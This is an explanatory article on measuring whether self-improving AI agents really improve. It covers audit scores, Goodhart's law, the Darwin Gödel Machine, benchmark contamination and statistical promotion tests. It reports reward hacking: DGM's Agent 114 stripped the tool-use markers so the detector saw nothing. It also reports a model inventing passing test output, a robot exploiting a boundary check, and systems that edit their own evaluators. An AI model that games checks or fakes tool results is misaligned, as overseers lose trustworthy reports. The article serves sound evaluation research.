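# Measuring whether a self-improving AI agent is really getting better

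## Self-improvement, scores and quality

A self-improving AI agent is a system that proposes changes to itself, tests them and keeps some of them for later work. Most current agents combine a language model, which produces text and code, with a harness, which consists of the prompts, memory, tools and control code that turn the model's output into actions. Developers use such agents to repair software, analyse scientific data and carry out AI research. Work on agents that take part in their own development has grown quickly. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, searched a large preprint server for papers on "recursive self-improvement" and found 173, 153 of them from 2026.

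The idea of self-improving machines is much older than language models. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces it through I. J. Good's 1966 speculation about machines that design more capable successors, and through EURISKO, a program of the early 1980s that rewrote its own problem-solving rules. EURISKO depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and pruned unproductive rules by hand. Present-day agents usually rely on an automatic score instead, but a rise in the score does not by itself show that the agent's work has improved.

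### The improvement loop

Suppose a software company runs an agent that repairs bugs. The company has collected 100 old bug reports, each with a set of automatic tests that should pass once the bug is gone. The agent repairs 50 of them. Improvement then proceeds in rounds:

1. The improver, the part of the system that proposes changes, reads the records of failed repairs and writes an edit. It might add an instruction to reproduce each bug before touching the code.
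2. The edited agent attempts the 100 bugs and repairs 54.
3. A fixed rule compares 54 with 50 and accepts the edited version as the new current system. This acceptance is a promotion. Had the edited agent repaired 49, the rule would have discarded it.
4. The next round starts from the promoted version.

The edit in this example changes only the harness. Ren and colleagues distinguish harness changes, which are quick to make and easy to reverse, from updates to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), which are slower but more stable. Chen and colleagues sort changes by what they affect. A task-local correction fixes one answer, and the system keeps nothing from it. A persistent change alters something that later tasks will use, such as a prompt, a memory file, a tool or the weights. A structural change alters the improver, so later proposals come from a different source. A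 criterion change alters the evaluator (the tests, the grading instructions or the definition of success). One system may make several of these changes at once, and none of them is an improvement just because the system keeps it. An agent can store a lesson that never helps again, and an improver may edit itself with no effect.

### Development score and audit score

The count out of 100 is the company's development score, which it uses to decide which changes to keep. Quality is the agent's expected score across all tasks of the kind the company cares about, at a fixed running cost. Nobody observes quality directly. Chen and colleagues write the development score as r = u + e, where u is quality and e is the error of the test.

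An audit score is a second estimate of u, from tasks and graders that played no part in choosing changes. The company could set aside 60 further bugs from other codebases, keep them away from the improver, and use them to test only versions it has already promoted. The tasks must be held out, meaning nobody has used them to pick changes, versions or settings. The grader must also be free of the systematic mistakes of the grader inside the loop, because new tasks do not help if they are graded with the same mistakes. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) adds a condition, common to several recent benchmarks, that the testers switch off self-improvement before the audit so that the agent cannot learn from the audit tasks while attempting them.

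If the development score rises from 50% to 70% over 30 rounds and the audit score rises from 48% to 55%, the gains are 20 points and 7 points. The 13-point difference between these gains is the optimism gap.

Audits can also show no gain. *RecurSciBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that do data-driven science, compared 24 self-modified versions of four agent systems with their starting points on 20 test tasks. The overall change ranged from −3.34% to +2.62%, and half the versions did worse than their starting points. All six versions of EvoScientist improved, while all six versions of SIA-H declined. Each of the 24 versions did worse on at least 8 of the 20 tasks, including those that improved on average.

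### Leading and lagging indicators

The company ultimately cares more about whether the repairs hold up than about either score. Three months after repairs go live, it can count how many its engineers had to reopen. That count is hard to dispute, but it is a lagging indicator, available only after the fact and far too late to stop tonight's promotion.

A leading indicator is a quantity that tends to move before the outcome of interest does. For the bug-fixing agent, candidates include the audit score, a widening optimism gap, and the share of repairs in which the agent edited a test file. Whether a quantity is a leading indicator depends on the outcome. The audit score leads the reopening count but lags behind the development score, which updates every round. Identifying a leading indicator also requires checking past records to see whether the quantity really moved first and how often it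 gave a false alarm.

The self-improvement loop selects on the development score, which makes the score a less reliable leading indicator of quality, even though it is easy to compute, available immediately and correlated with quality at the start.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Charles Goodhart, writing in 1975 about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Scott Garrabrant argued in a blog post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, that the phrase covers at least four different mechanisms, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) gave simple models of them in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. In their set-up, someone has a goal G but can see only a proxy M, and accepts whatever scores above a threshold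 on M. The improvement loop fits this description closely, with quality as G, the development score as M, and the current version's score as the threshold.

In the **regressional** case, selecting for a high proxy score also selects for the error in that score. In the coding example, the model's output is partly random, so a version repairs four extra bugs one night by chance, and the loop promotes it.

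The size of the effect is easy to work out in a simple case. Let the candidates' true quality vary around an average of 50 points, and let the test add an error that is independent of quality and varies around zero. Both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with the same variance. A candidate scores 60. Its quality and its error must together account for the extra 10 points, and since the two vary in exactly the same way, neither has a claim to the larger share. Each contributes 5 on average. The candidate is 10 points above average by score and has an expected quality only 5 points above average. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the general rule, which for an error that averages zero reads:

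expected quality = average + (score − average) × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If the error has three times the variance of quality, only a quarter of a 10-point lead, or 2.5 points, is expected to reflect better quality. If the two variances are equal and the error is independent between runs, averaging four runs cuts the error variance to a quarter and raises the expected advantage to 8 points. Repeating the test doesn't reduce error from the peculiarities of the 100 bugs, which are the same in every run.

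This variant is unavoidable with any inexact measure, but it is the mildest. *Goodhart Taxonomy* points out that the top scorer is still the best bet, although its score overestimates its quality. The post recommends selecting with one proxy and estimating quality with another whose error is independent, which is how an audit score works. In the worked example, candidates that scored 60 would average 55 on the second test.

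The mildness depends on the bell curve, though. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the error, or how often very large errors occur. In the weak form of the law, optimising the measure further is useless for the goal, and in the strong form it does harm. The strong form is more likely when the error has a long tail.

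In the **extremal** variant, a relationship that held among ordinary cases breaks down where the proxy takes extreme values. Among versions that repair 40 to 70 of the bugs, a higher count goes with sounder code, but near 100 the last few gains come from special-case code that fits the tests' particular inputs. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between the regressional and extremal variants to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that the extremal variant is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply.

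Gao and colleagues measured such a turn in an experiment. They used a large reward model, which predicts which of two answers people will prefer, in place of human judgement, and trained smaller reward models on its choices. They then optimised a language model against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores climbed, while the large model's score rose and then fell. When the researchers drew many answers and kept the one a smaller model scored highest, the gain in the large model's score followed the formula d(α − βd). Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the selected answers have moved from the language model's ordinary output, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and falls to zero at twice that distance. Regressional error of the kind in the worked example cannot produce a fall,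 so the researchers attribute the fall mainly to the extremal variant. Because the large model stood in for people, the experiment is evidence about the mechanism rather than about human judgement.

In the **causal** case, the proxy is correlated with the goal but does not cause it, so raising the proxy does not improve the goal. For example, an agent that understands a bug tends to write both a good repair and a long explanation. If the improver instructs the agent to write long explanations, a grader that favours them will give the same code a higher score. Garrabrant's post treats this as a minor worry when developers only choose among algorithms by test results, because the choice does not change how an algorithm performs. That reasoning does not apply to a self-improving loop, where the improver edits the agent using the score as a guide.

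**Adversarial.** Another party with different goals manipulates the proxy. For example, an agent that is promoted based on its pass rate might rewrite the test runner to report success on bugs that remain. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak for such strategies and warned against extrapolating their curves to systems capable of them.

Manheim and Garrabrant note that the variants of Goodhart's law often occur together. Reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what it was meant to measure, may involve several of them.

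### Why a loop strains a measure

Testing a finished agent once barely affects the test's reliability, but a self-improvement loop may reuse the same 100 bugs hundreds of times. Each comparison is another chance to select a proposed change because of a lucky score, so the development score can rise even when none of the changes help.

The improver also reads which tests failed and with what messages, and it writes the next change in response. If the tests have a weakness, a change that exploits it scores higher, survives and becomes the base for further changes. Chen and colleagues describe a robotics loop that promoted a change only after it had passed replays, paired trials on fresh scenes and a held-out task. The test for reaching an object used a spherical boundary around it, and the agent learned to stop exactly on that boundary. The target task never succeeded in 123 rounds.

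Fresh tests help with part of this. Gao and colleagues calculated that if developers collected new human feedback in k stages rather than once, the final true reward would rise by an amount proportional to log k, assuming the constants in their formula stay the same from stage to stage. The gain comes entirely from the β term, the extremal part. Renewing the feedback does not change the regressional part.

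A self-improving system may also edit the test. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that described their own systems as recursively self-improving. In 14 of them, the system changed its own evaluator, grading instructions or tests, and 8 of those 14 reported no fixed outside reference to govern the changes. Without one, a score of 62 in round 5 and a score of 70 in round 20 are not on the same scale, and the increase could come from a more lenient evaluator instead of a better agent.

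### Five claims behind one rising score

Even if the audit confirms that the bug-fixing agent has improved, people may interpret its rising curve quite differently. Chen and colleagues distinguish five claims, each with its own evidence.

| Claim | Meaning for the coding agent | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Better product | The final agent repairs more bugs than the original | A gain on held-out tasks, with an independent grader and equal running budgets |
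| Accumulation | Quality rose across successive promotions | Audit scores for each retained version, on one fixed set of tasks |
| Repeatability | A fresh run from the original agent would also bring a gain | At least two independent runs of the whole loop, each with an audit |
| Better improver | The later improver produces better successors than the earlier one | A swap test: both improvers start from the same system with the same budget |
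| Compounding | The improver's advantage itself keeps growing | Repeated swap tests over a stated period, with the total cost |

The claims do not build on one another in a fixed order. A loop can produce a gain on every run even if each gain comes from one early jump and nothing accumulates afterwards. Testing one finished agent repeatedly, a common substitute for repeating the runs, measures how consistent that agent is, but not whether the loop would produce another like it. A loop whose improver never changes can still satisfy the claims of a better product, accumulation and repeatability, and many useful systems work this way.

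Self-improvement is recursive only if the mechanism that makes the improvements also gets better, and a better successor is weak evidence of that. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out that a successor may score higher because of accumulated experience or a stronger starting system, even if the mechanism hasn't changed.

Published studies test some of their claims more often than others. Chen and colleagues counted 90 studies, of which 54 tested the product on tasks that had no role in selection. Of the 45 that claimed accumulation, 27 ran audits across rounds or checkpoints. Only 10 of the 90 reported development and audit scores for the same rounds, which are needed to see an optimism gap develop. Twenty studies audited two or more runs of the full loop. Of the 26 that claimed a better improver, 4 compared an earlier improver with a later one from identical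 starting points at equal budgets.

These figures probably overstate how common the tests are. Most of the codes came from an AI-assisted reading, and in a random sample checked by human readers, the share of studies with a properly separate product test was 45% rather than 60%, and the share with audited reruns was 14% rather than 22%. The count also records only whether studies reported a test, not its result, so a missing test doesn't mean that a loop failed. It gives no figure for compounding, which is what readers are most likely to infer from an accelerating development score. A fixed improver can also produce that acceleration if it reaches a version of the agent that happens to be easier to improve.

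## The Darwin Gödel Machine's benchmark score

In 2007 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are not feasible for practical AI systems. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test of each changed agent on a coding benchmark. Their Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) was a joint project of the University of British Columbia and the Japanese company Sakana AI. It raised its score on one benchmark from 20.0% to 50.0% with no human editing the agent's code.

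The benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, mostly bugs, from open-source Python projects. The agent receives the issue and the project's code as it stood before the fix. It solves the task if its changes pass the tests for that issue and break nothing that worked before. The DGM also ran on Polyglot, a set of shorter exercises in six programming languages. Most of these exercises need changes to only one file.

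### How the DGM makes new agents

The starting agent is deliberately simple. It connects Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, to two tools, one that runs shell commands and one that displays a file or overwrites it entirely. The DGM edits only the harness, not the model's weights.

Each iteration produces one new agent:

1. The system draws a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far.
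2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a software issue.
3. The parent implements the proposal in its own code, which creates a child.
4. The system tests the child on the benchmark. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, whatever its score.

A low score therefore doesn't eliminate an agent, but it does make the agent a less likely parent. For an agent that solves a share α of its tasks and already has n working children, the weight in the draw is:

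weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

A childless agent that solves 50% of its tasks has a weight of 0.5. Once it has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05, about the same as for a childless agent that solves 20% (0.047). The rule favours high scorers, but less so as they gain working children, which gives lower scorers a better chance of being chosen. This had some effect, since the ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent include two, from iterations 4 and 56, that scored worse than their parents.

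The diagnosis in step 2 is a possible leak because the prompt to o1 includes the benchmark's private tests for the failed task, which the agent can't see while solving it. With those tests, o1 could suggest changes that hard-code a solution into the agent. Zhang and colleagues instructed o1 to suggest improvements that would help on any project, and they found no hard-coded solutions when they inspected the logs and code changes.

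### What the scores measured

Zhang and colleagues estimate that 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350 to run, and the whole 80-iteration run took two weeks and cost about $22,000. To limit the cost, they tested agents in stages. Every new agent first attempted 10 tasks, mainly to check that it could still edit a codebase. Those that passed attempted 50 more. Only agents that solved over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranked among the archive's top two attempted another 140, for 200 in all. If each task were a coin toss, the standard deviation of a score would be about 6.5 percentage points on 60 tasks and 3.5 on 200, so a rule like this can also favour lucky agents.

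The final score of 50.0% is for the 200-task subset, which draws on only three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench. Of the 200 tasks, 153 come from the web framework Django. The subset doesn't seem unusually easy, at least for one other agent. OpenHands with CodeAct v2.1, a human-built agent that uses the same Claude model, solved 53.0% of the full benchmark and 51.0% of these 200 tasks.

Still, 50.0% is a development score, because results on these tasks helped decide which agents became parents and which one counted as the best. This kind of selection can inflate a score. In the Polyglot run, the score on the 50 tasks used in the search rose from 14.0% to 38.0%, a gain of 24 points. When Zhang and colleagues tested the first and best agents on the full benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain of 16.5 points. The optimism gap is 7.5 points, which is probably an underestimate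 because the full benchmark also contains the tasks used in the search. Zhang and colleagues report no such check on the 300 remaining tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

Three runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Those figures match scores of 38%, 42% and 42% on 50 tasks, so they show that the self-improvement loop can repeatedly raise its development score, but not that the gain on the full benchmark is equally stable.

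The changes look sensible. The DGM let its agents view selected lines of a file and replace a piece of text without rewriting everything around it. It added a check that rejects an answer if it is empty or only edits test files, and then tries again. Later agents generated several solutions and used a model to choose among them. Some of these changes improve accuracy by using more computing, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the better agents cost more to run. The 30-point gain was therefore not measured at equal running cost.

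### Does a better coder make a better improver?

The design depends on the assumption, which Zhang and colleagues state openly, that a higher score on coding benchmarks indicates better coding ability and hence a better ability to self-modify. They argue that an agent modifies itself by editing a codebase, which is the skill the benchmark tests. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI's own account of the project, presents this assumption as a result.

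However, the argument applies to only part of the improver. The agent implements the changes, but o1 decides what to change, and neither o1 nor the rule for choosing parents improves.

Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with two baselines that each lacked one component, and with a greedy variant that always chose the highest-scoring agent as the parent.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (50 tasks) | New agents that could still edit code (SWE-bench) |
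|---|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| No self-improvement: the original agent makes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| No archive: the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |
| Greedy: the highest scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% | not reported |

The SWE-bench score rose 30 points when the agents modified themselves and 19 points when the original agent made every modification. Most of the headline gain therefore did not require the improver to get better. Self-modification without the archive produced almost no gain.

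The last column is more direct evidence about the ability to self-modify. About half the full DGM's new agents could still edit code, compared with a third in the baseline without self-improvement. This is plausible because an agent that can replace one line is less likely to ruin a file than one that must rewrite it all. But the two runs soon had different archives, and some codebases may be easier to modify than others. The budgets also differed, since each baseline cost about $10,000, less than half as much as the full system. A swap test between the original agent and a later one would have avoided both problems.

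The greedy variant, which always chooses the highest-scoring agent, did little better than the baseline without self-improvement. This casts doubt on the assumption that the highest scorer is reliably the best improver, but the variant also explores fewer designs, which could explain the result even if the assumption is true. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) also question the assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, and judge an agent by the scores of its descendants.

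### Transfer to other models and tasks

A change that suits only one model or one set of tasks should stop helping when the agent uses a different model or faces different tasks. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues took the best agent from each run, replaced its model or moved it to the other benchmark, and compared it with the starting agent under the same conditions. In the original runs, the agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to solve SWE-bench tasks and OpenAI's o3-mini to solve Polyglot tasks.

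| Developed on | Tested on | Model | Starting agent | Best agent | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | The same 200 tasks | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | 10.0 |
| SWE-bench | The same 200 tasks | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 |
| Polyglot | Full Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% | 1.3 |
| Polyglot | Full Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% | 1.2 |
| SWE-bench | Full Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 28.9% | 14.7 |
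| Polyglot | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 24.5% | 4.5 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements generalise across models and tasks. That conclusion is fair for the agent developed on SWE-bench. Its gain was larger with Claude 3.7 Sonnet than with the model used during development. It also gained 14.7 points on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent developed on Polyglot. Its transfer ratio (the gain on new tasks divided by the gain on the development tasks) was about 0.5.

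The agent developed on Polyglot did much worse. Its 16.5-point gain on the full benchmark shrank to little more than a point when a Claude model replaced o3-mini, possibly because its changes mostly made up for weaknesses of o3-mini that the Claude models didn't share. On SWE-bench it gained 4.5 points, a transfer ratio of about 0.2.

Transfer between languages was stronger. An agent developed only on Polyglot's Python exercises performed about as well in the other languages as one developed on all six.

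### The missing tool-use markers

The clearest case of a misleading score comes from a separate experiment, in which Zhang and colleagues asked the DGM to correct a fault in its own behaviour. When its input became very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without calling the tool. In one log, it wrote output for six tests that had never run, reporting that all of them had passed in 0.001 seconds. It added that this speed was expected because the tests only simulated the program they were checking. Sakana AI explains that such a log then becomes part of the model's input, so the agent continues as if its code had passed.

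The researchers scored agents on this fault. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks and could earn up to 2 points on each. It earned up to 1 point for a log without invented tool use. Once the log was clean, it could earn up to 1 more point if the model used tools in all its calls, so an agent could not earn both points by never using a tool. The final score was the average over the three tasks.

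To detect made-up tool calls, the researchers had the agent's code write special markers into the record every time a tool actually ran. When the model made up a tool call, it imitated these records, including the markers. A checking function searched the model's own text for the markers, which should not have appeared there. The researchers hid this function from the agents because they had found that agents exploited the score more often when they could see the function. They also told the agents not to change the markers, but the code that wrote the markers was part of the codebase the agents were editing.

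In a run of 150 iterations, the DGM produced Agent 96, which scored 1.67. The agent's ancestors had first improved the logging of tool calls and then tried several remedies for invented calls, such as deleting a call from the text when no tool had run. Zhang and colleagues judged that Agent 96 had reduced the problem to some extent without exploiting the score.

Agent 114 earned a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications because it had removed the markers from the record. The model then had no markers to copy, so the checking function found nothing even when the model invented a tool call. The score indicated that the problem was completely solved, and agent 114 ranked above the agent that had made some real progress.

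The researchers found this out from the code changes. The DGM stores every modification with the agent it came from, and Sakana AI says this traceable lineage let them catch the problem quickly. The decisive edit is short and could pass for routine tidying. It replaces the text markers with a structured record of each tool call, and a comment in the code describes it that way. Only a reviewer who knew what the markers were for could see that the edit disabled the detector.

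The code change can't establish whether the removal was deliberate, although The Decoder's news report, *Sakana AI's Darwin-Gödel Machine evolves by rewriting its own code*, describes it that way. The model may have been trying to defeat the detector, or it may have reorganised the logging and ignored an instruction. The loop would have rewarded the edit either way. A record of tool calls kept outside the agent's codebase would have been safer, because the researchers could have checked the model's claims against it even if the agent changed its own logs.

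### The decline of SWE-bench Verified

The DGM's main result also depends on the quality of SWE-bench Verified, and confidence in that benchmark has fallen sharply since the runs. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench and keeping 500. In February 2026 the company announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

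One reason was faulty tests. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each. It found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of at least 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a particular function name that the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. Because OpenAI audited only tasks that were difficult for o3, the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The flawed tasks it found make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

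The other reason was that models had seen the answers. SWE-bench tasks come from public code, which developers also use to train models. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task over 15 turns, and each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. OpenAI's four examples of this problem are all among the DGM's 200 tasks. The DGM used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is older than the models OpenAI tested, so this doesn't prove that Sonnet had memorised those tasks. Zhang and colleagues thought SWE-bench was probably in the training data of current models, and that Polyglot was less likely to be.

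*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) later estimated how much such familiarity contributes to a score by disguising the projects. The researchers renamed files and functions, reordered code and rewrote passages without changing what the code did. GPT-5.4-mini's score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 46.8% to 35.6%, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash's from 72.8% to 66.8%. The disguise could have made the tasks harder, so the researchers also applied it to 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 17.27% of these with or without the disguise, although it needed more steps with it.

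According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic screens the benchmark for tasks that its models may have memorised and leaves them out of its headline scores. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later audited that one too, after the best scores on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

### How to read the 50%

The DGM's score of 50.0% does not mean the agent can fix half of all real bugs. Flawed tests may have lowered the score by rejecting correct solutions, and memorised answers may have raised it. The size of either effect on these 200 tasks is unknown. Comparing the score with a newer model's would also be a mistake, because the newer model may have seen more of the answers.

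Comparing two agents built on the same model is safer, because whatever the model memorized in training is available to both, and both take the same tests. Wu, He and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *BenchChecker*. They estimated which tasks a model had probably seen in training and recalculated the published scores without them. Seven of the top ten entries for SWE-bench Verified used models from the Claude 4 family in different harnesses, and their scores all fell by a similar share, 8% to 11%.

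If the DGM's agents lost 10% of their scores in the same way, the starting agent would fall from 20% to 18% and the best from 50% to 45%, so the gain would shrink from 30 percentage points to 27. On the same tasks and with the same model, the best DGM agent scored 50.0% and OpenHands scored 51.0%, and that comparison would hardly change.

Using the same model doesn't fully remove the problem, though. Wu and colleagues studied finished agents from a public leaderboard, whereas the DGM searched for harness changes that raised the score on particular tasks. Such a search could favour changes that help a model use what it has memorized, for example by giving it more attempts. The agent's Polyglot result is better evidence against that explanation, because the agent doubled the starting score on tasks that had played no part in its development.

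## Chance gains on a reused benchmark

The Darwin Gödel Machine evaluated dozens of agents on the same few tasks, so the development score had many chances to rise by luck. Chen and colleagues calculated how large this effect would be in an idealised loop.

### A loop in which no proposal helps

Suppose the improver at the bug-fixing company still proposes edits, but they no longer help, so every edited agent is exactly as good as the original. The company scores the original and then 99 edited versions on its old bug reports. Whenever a version scores higher than the current one, the company promotes it and compares later versions with its score.

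The current version always holds the highest score so far, so a proposal succeeds only by setting a record. The first proposal competes with one earlier score. The two differ only by chance, so the proposal has a 1 in 2 chance of being higher. The second proposal is one of three scores, each equally likely to be the highest, so its chance is 1 in 3. The 99th proposal is the 100th score, and its chance is 1 in 100. The expected number of promotions is the sum of these chances:

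1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

None of these promotions reflects a real improvement. The final development score is the highest of 100 random draws. If the scoring errors are normally distributed, it is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the agent's true quality. With a standard deviation of 4 points, the company sees a gain of about 10 points, while the expected gain on an audit is zero.

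The curve would also look believable, because progress would seem fast at first and then slow, much as it would for an agent approaching its limit. The first 9 proposals produce 1.9 promotions on average, and the other 90 produce only 2.3. With 1,000 proposals, the loop produces 6.5 false promotions and an apparent gain of about 3.2 standard deviations. The apparent gain depends on the total number of candidates the company scores, regardless of how it divides them into rounds.

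The calculation assumes that every candidate has the same true quality as the original. It also assumes that the scoring errors are independent and come from a single continuous distribution, which rules out ties, and that the audit's error averages zero for whichever version the loop selects.

In real loops, the false gain can be smaller or larger than these assumptions imply. Versions that attempt the same bugs share some of their error, because an easy set of bugs raises all their scores. This shared error cancels when the company compares two versions. If three quarters of the error variance is common to all versions, the false gain halves to about 1.25 standard deviations, although the expected number of promotions stays at 4.2. If all the error is common, every version ties and the loop promotes nothing.

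Other departures make matters worse. If the company rescores the current version in every round, that version no longer keeps a lucky old score that is hard to beat, so about half of the 99 useless proposals would beat it by chance. Chen and colleagues therefore treat their result as a reference point, not as a limit on the error in real loops.

A developer can estimate the chance gain in a particular loop by running it with shuffled feedback or with proposals that cannot help. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies and found that 17 used a control of this kind. The number that used a promotion rule allowing for noise in the scores was also 17.

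### Three sources of false promotion

The idealised loop combines two problems and leaves out a third. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) separates them as follows.

Choosing the highest-scoring of several candidates favours those with lucky scores. Suppose the company tests eight useless candidates in a round, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, there is a 34% chance that at least one candidate passes.

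False promotions accumulate over many rounds of testing. Even with only one useless candidate per round, the same 5% test would produce about ten of them in 200 rounds.

Adapting proposals to earlier results is a different problem because it arises only when the loop reuses its tasks. Suppose the improver tries 60 rewordings of the agent's prompt, none of which affects quality. By chance, about ten of them score at least one standard error higher than the current version (a standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a measurement). The improver then combines those ten because they scored well. If their effects on the score add up, the apparent gain is ten times as large as for a single rewording, while the random error grows only by the square root of ten. The combined version now scores at least 3.2 standard errors above the current one. A standard test would put the probability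 of such a result arising by chance at less than 1 in 1,000, yet the combined version would show no gain on new bugs.

The usual statistical corrections require stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. They account for choosing among candidates and for repeated testing, but not for the combined rewordings, because they rest on the assumption that nobody used the test data to design the candidates.

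### Testing each candidate

A simple remedy is to require evidence before each promotion. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proposes a test that works like a series of bets. The candidate and the current version attempt the same tasks, and the test ignores every task on which both succeed or both fail. The test starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets half its money on the candidate at each remaining task. A win multiplies the money by 1.5, and a loss multiplies it by 0.5.

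If the candidate is no better than the current version, the bets are fair at best, and the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. PACE promotes the candidate when the money reaches that level, and eight straight wins are enough to get there. The 5% limit holds whenever testing stops, so the developer can cut testing costs by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong.

The test is worse at detecting small improvements. One win and one loss together leave three quarters of the money, so at this stake the money tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than about 63% of the tasks on which the versions differ. In one of ZayxShawn's experiments, a true improvement of about 18 percentage points was available. PACE gained 14 points on average with no false promotions. A greedy rule, which promoted any candidate with a higher score, gained all 18 but made some false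 promotions.

ZayxShawn also ran the loop when no large improvement was available. The agents used small Qwen2.5 language models to solve school arithmetic problems, and the improver edited their instructions. Each promotion was based on 40 problems, and a separate 120 were used for the audit. The greedy rule made between 13 and 21 promotions per run, depending on the model, and 72% to 100% of them showed no gain in the audit. PACE averaged fewer than one promotion per run.

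Under the greedy rule, the weakest agent lost 4.9 points of accuracy on average, while the strongest had no net change even though all its promotions were false. These averages come from only three runs per model, and an audit of 120 problems can mislabel small changes.

PACE's guarantee applies to each candidate separately, so a 5% limit allows an average of ten false promotions across 200 useless candidates. The proof also requires that each bet be fair for a useless candidate, which may not hold if the improver has fitted the candidate to the same 40 problems. ZayxShawn acknowledges this and relies on the experiments to show that the rule works in practice.

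### A guarantee for the whole run

Another way to protect a reused test set is to limit what it reveals. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced the reusable holdout in 2015. It allows repeated queries to a test set and uses methods from differential privacy to limit how much any single example can affect a result. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed the Ladder the same year for machine-learning competitions. It releases a new, rounded score only when an entry clearly improves on the best so far.

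Sun and colleagues combine limited feedback with a statistical test in a method called REUSE. At a 5% error level, it guarantees with at least 95% probability that every promotion in the whole run is a true improvement. Each round has four steps:

1. The improver proposes up to K candidates. It may use separate development data and its record of past promotion decisions, but it never sees scores or individual results from the evaluation set.
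2. REUSE runs each candidate and the current version on the same evaluation tasks. It counts the tasks on which only the candidate succeeds and those on which only the current version succeeds.
3. It applies a sign test, which gives the probability that a fair coin would produce at least as many wins for the candidate. If the two versions differ on 200 tasks and the candidate wins 120, that probability is about 0.003. The candidate passes if the probability is below a limit that depends on the history of the run.
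4. REUSE promotes the passing candidate with the largest gain, or nobody if none passes. It tells the improver only this decision.

The guarantee is possible because the feedback is limited. Before the run, one could in principle list what the improver would propose after every possible sequence of decisions. The list would be enormous, but it would not depend on the evaluation set, because the decisions are the only information the improver gets about that set. No candidate on the list is therefore fitted to the evaluation tasks, so the ordinary sign test is valid for each one. The actual run follows only one sequence of decisions. If the error limits for all possible comparisons add up to no more than 5%, the guarantee holds whichever sequence occurs.

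At round t, after p promotions, the earlier promotions could have fallen in C(t − 1, p) different sets of rounds, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Each promotion could have selected any of K candidates. REUSE therefore gives each comparison this share of the total error level α:

δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p + 1)]

The factors t(t + 1) and (p + 1)(p + 2) divide the budget among rounds and numbers of promotions, so the developer does not have to decide in advance when to stop. REUSE allots half of δ to the sign test and half to a lower bound on the size of the gain.

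### The smallest detectable gain

The guarantee becomes more expensive as the run goes on. With n evaluation tasks, and versions that differ on a share d of them, the smallest gain that REUSE can reliably detect is approximately:

smallest gain = √(2d × ln(2/δ) / n)

With eight candidates per round and a 5% error level, δ at round 1 is 0.05 / (2 × 2 × 8), or about 0.0016. If the benchmark has 2,000 tasks and the two versions differ on 10% of them, the smallest detectable gain is about 2.7 percentage points. With a gain of this size, the candidate does better on about 127 of those 200 tasks and worse on about 73.

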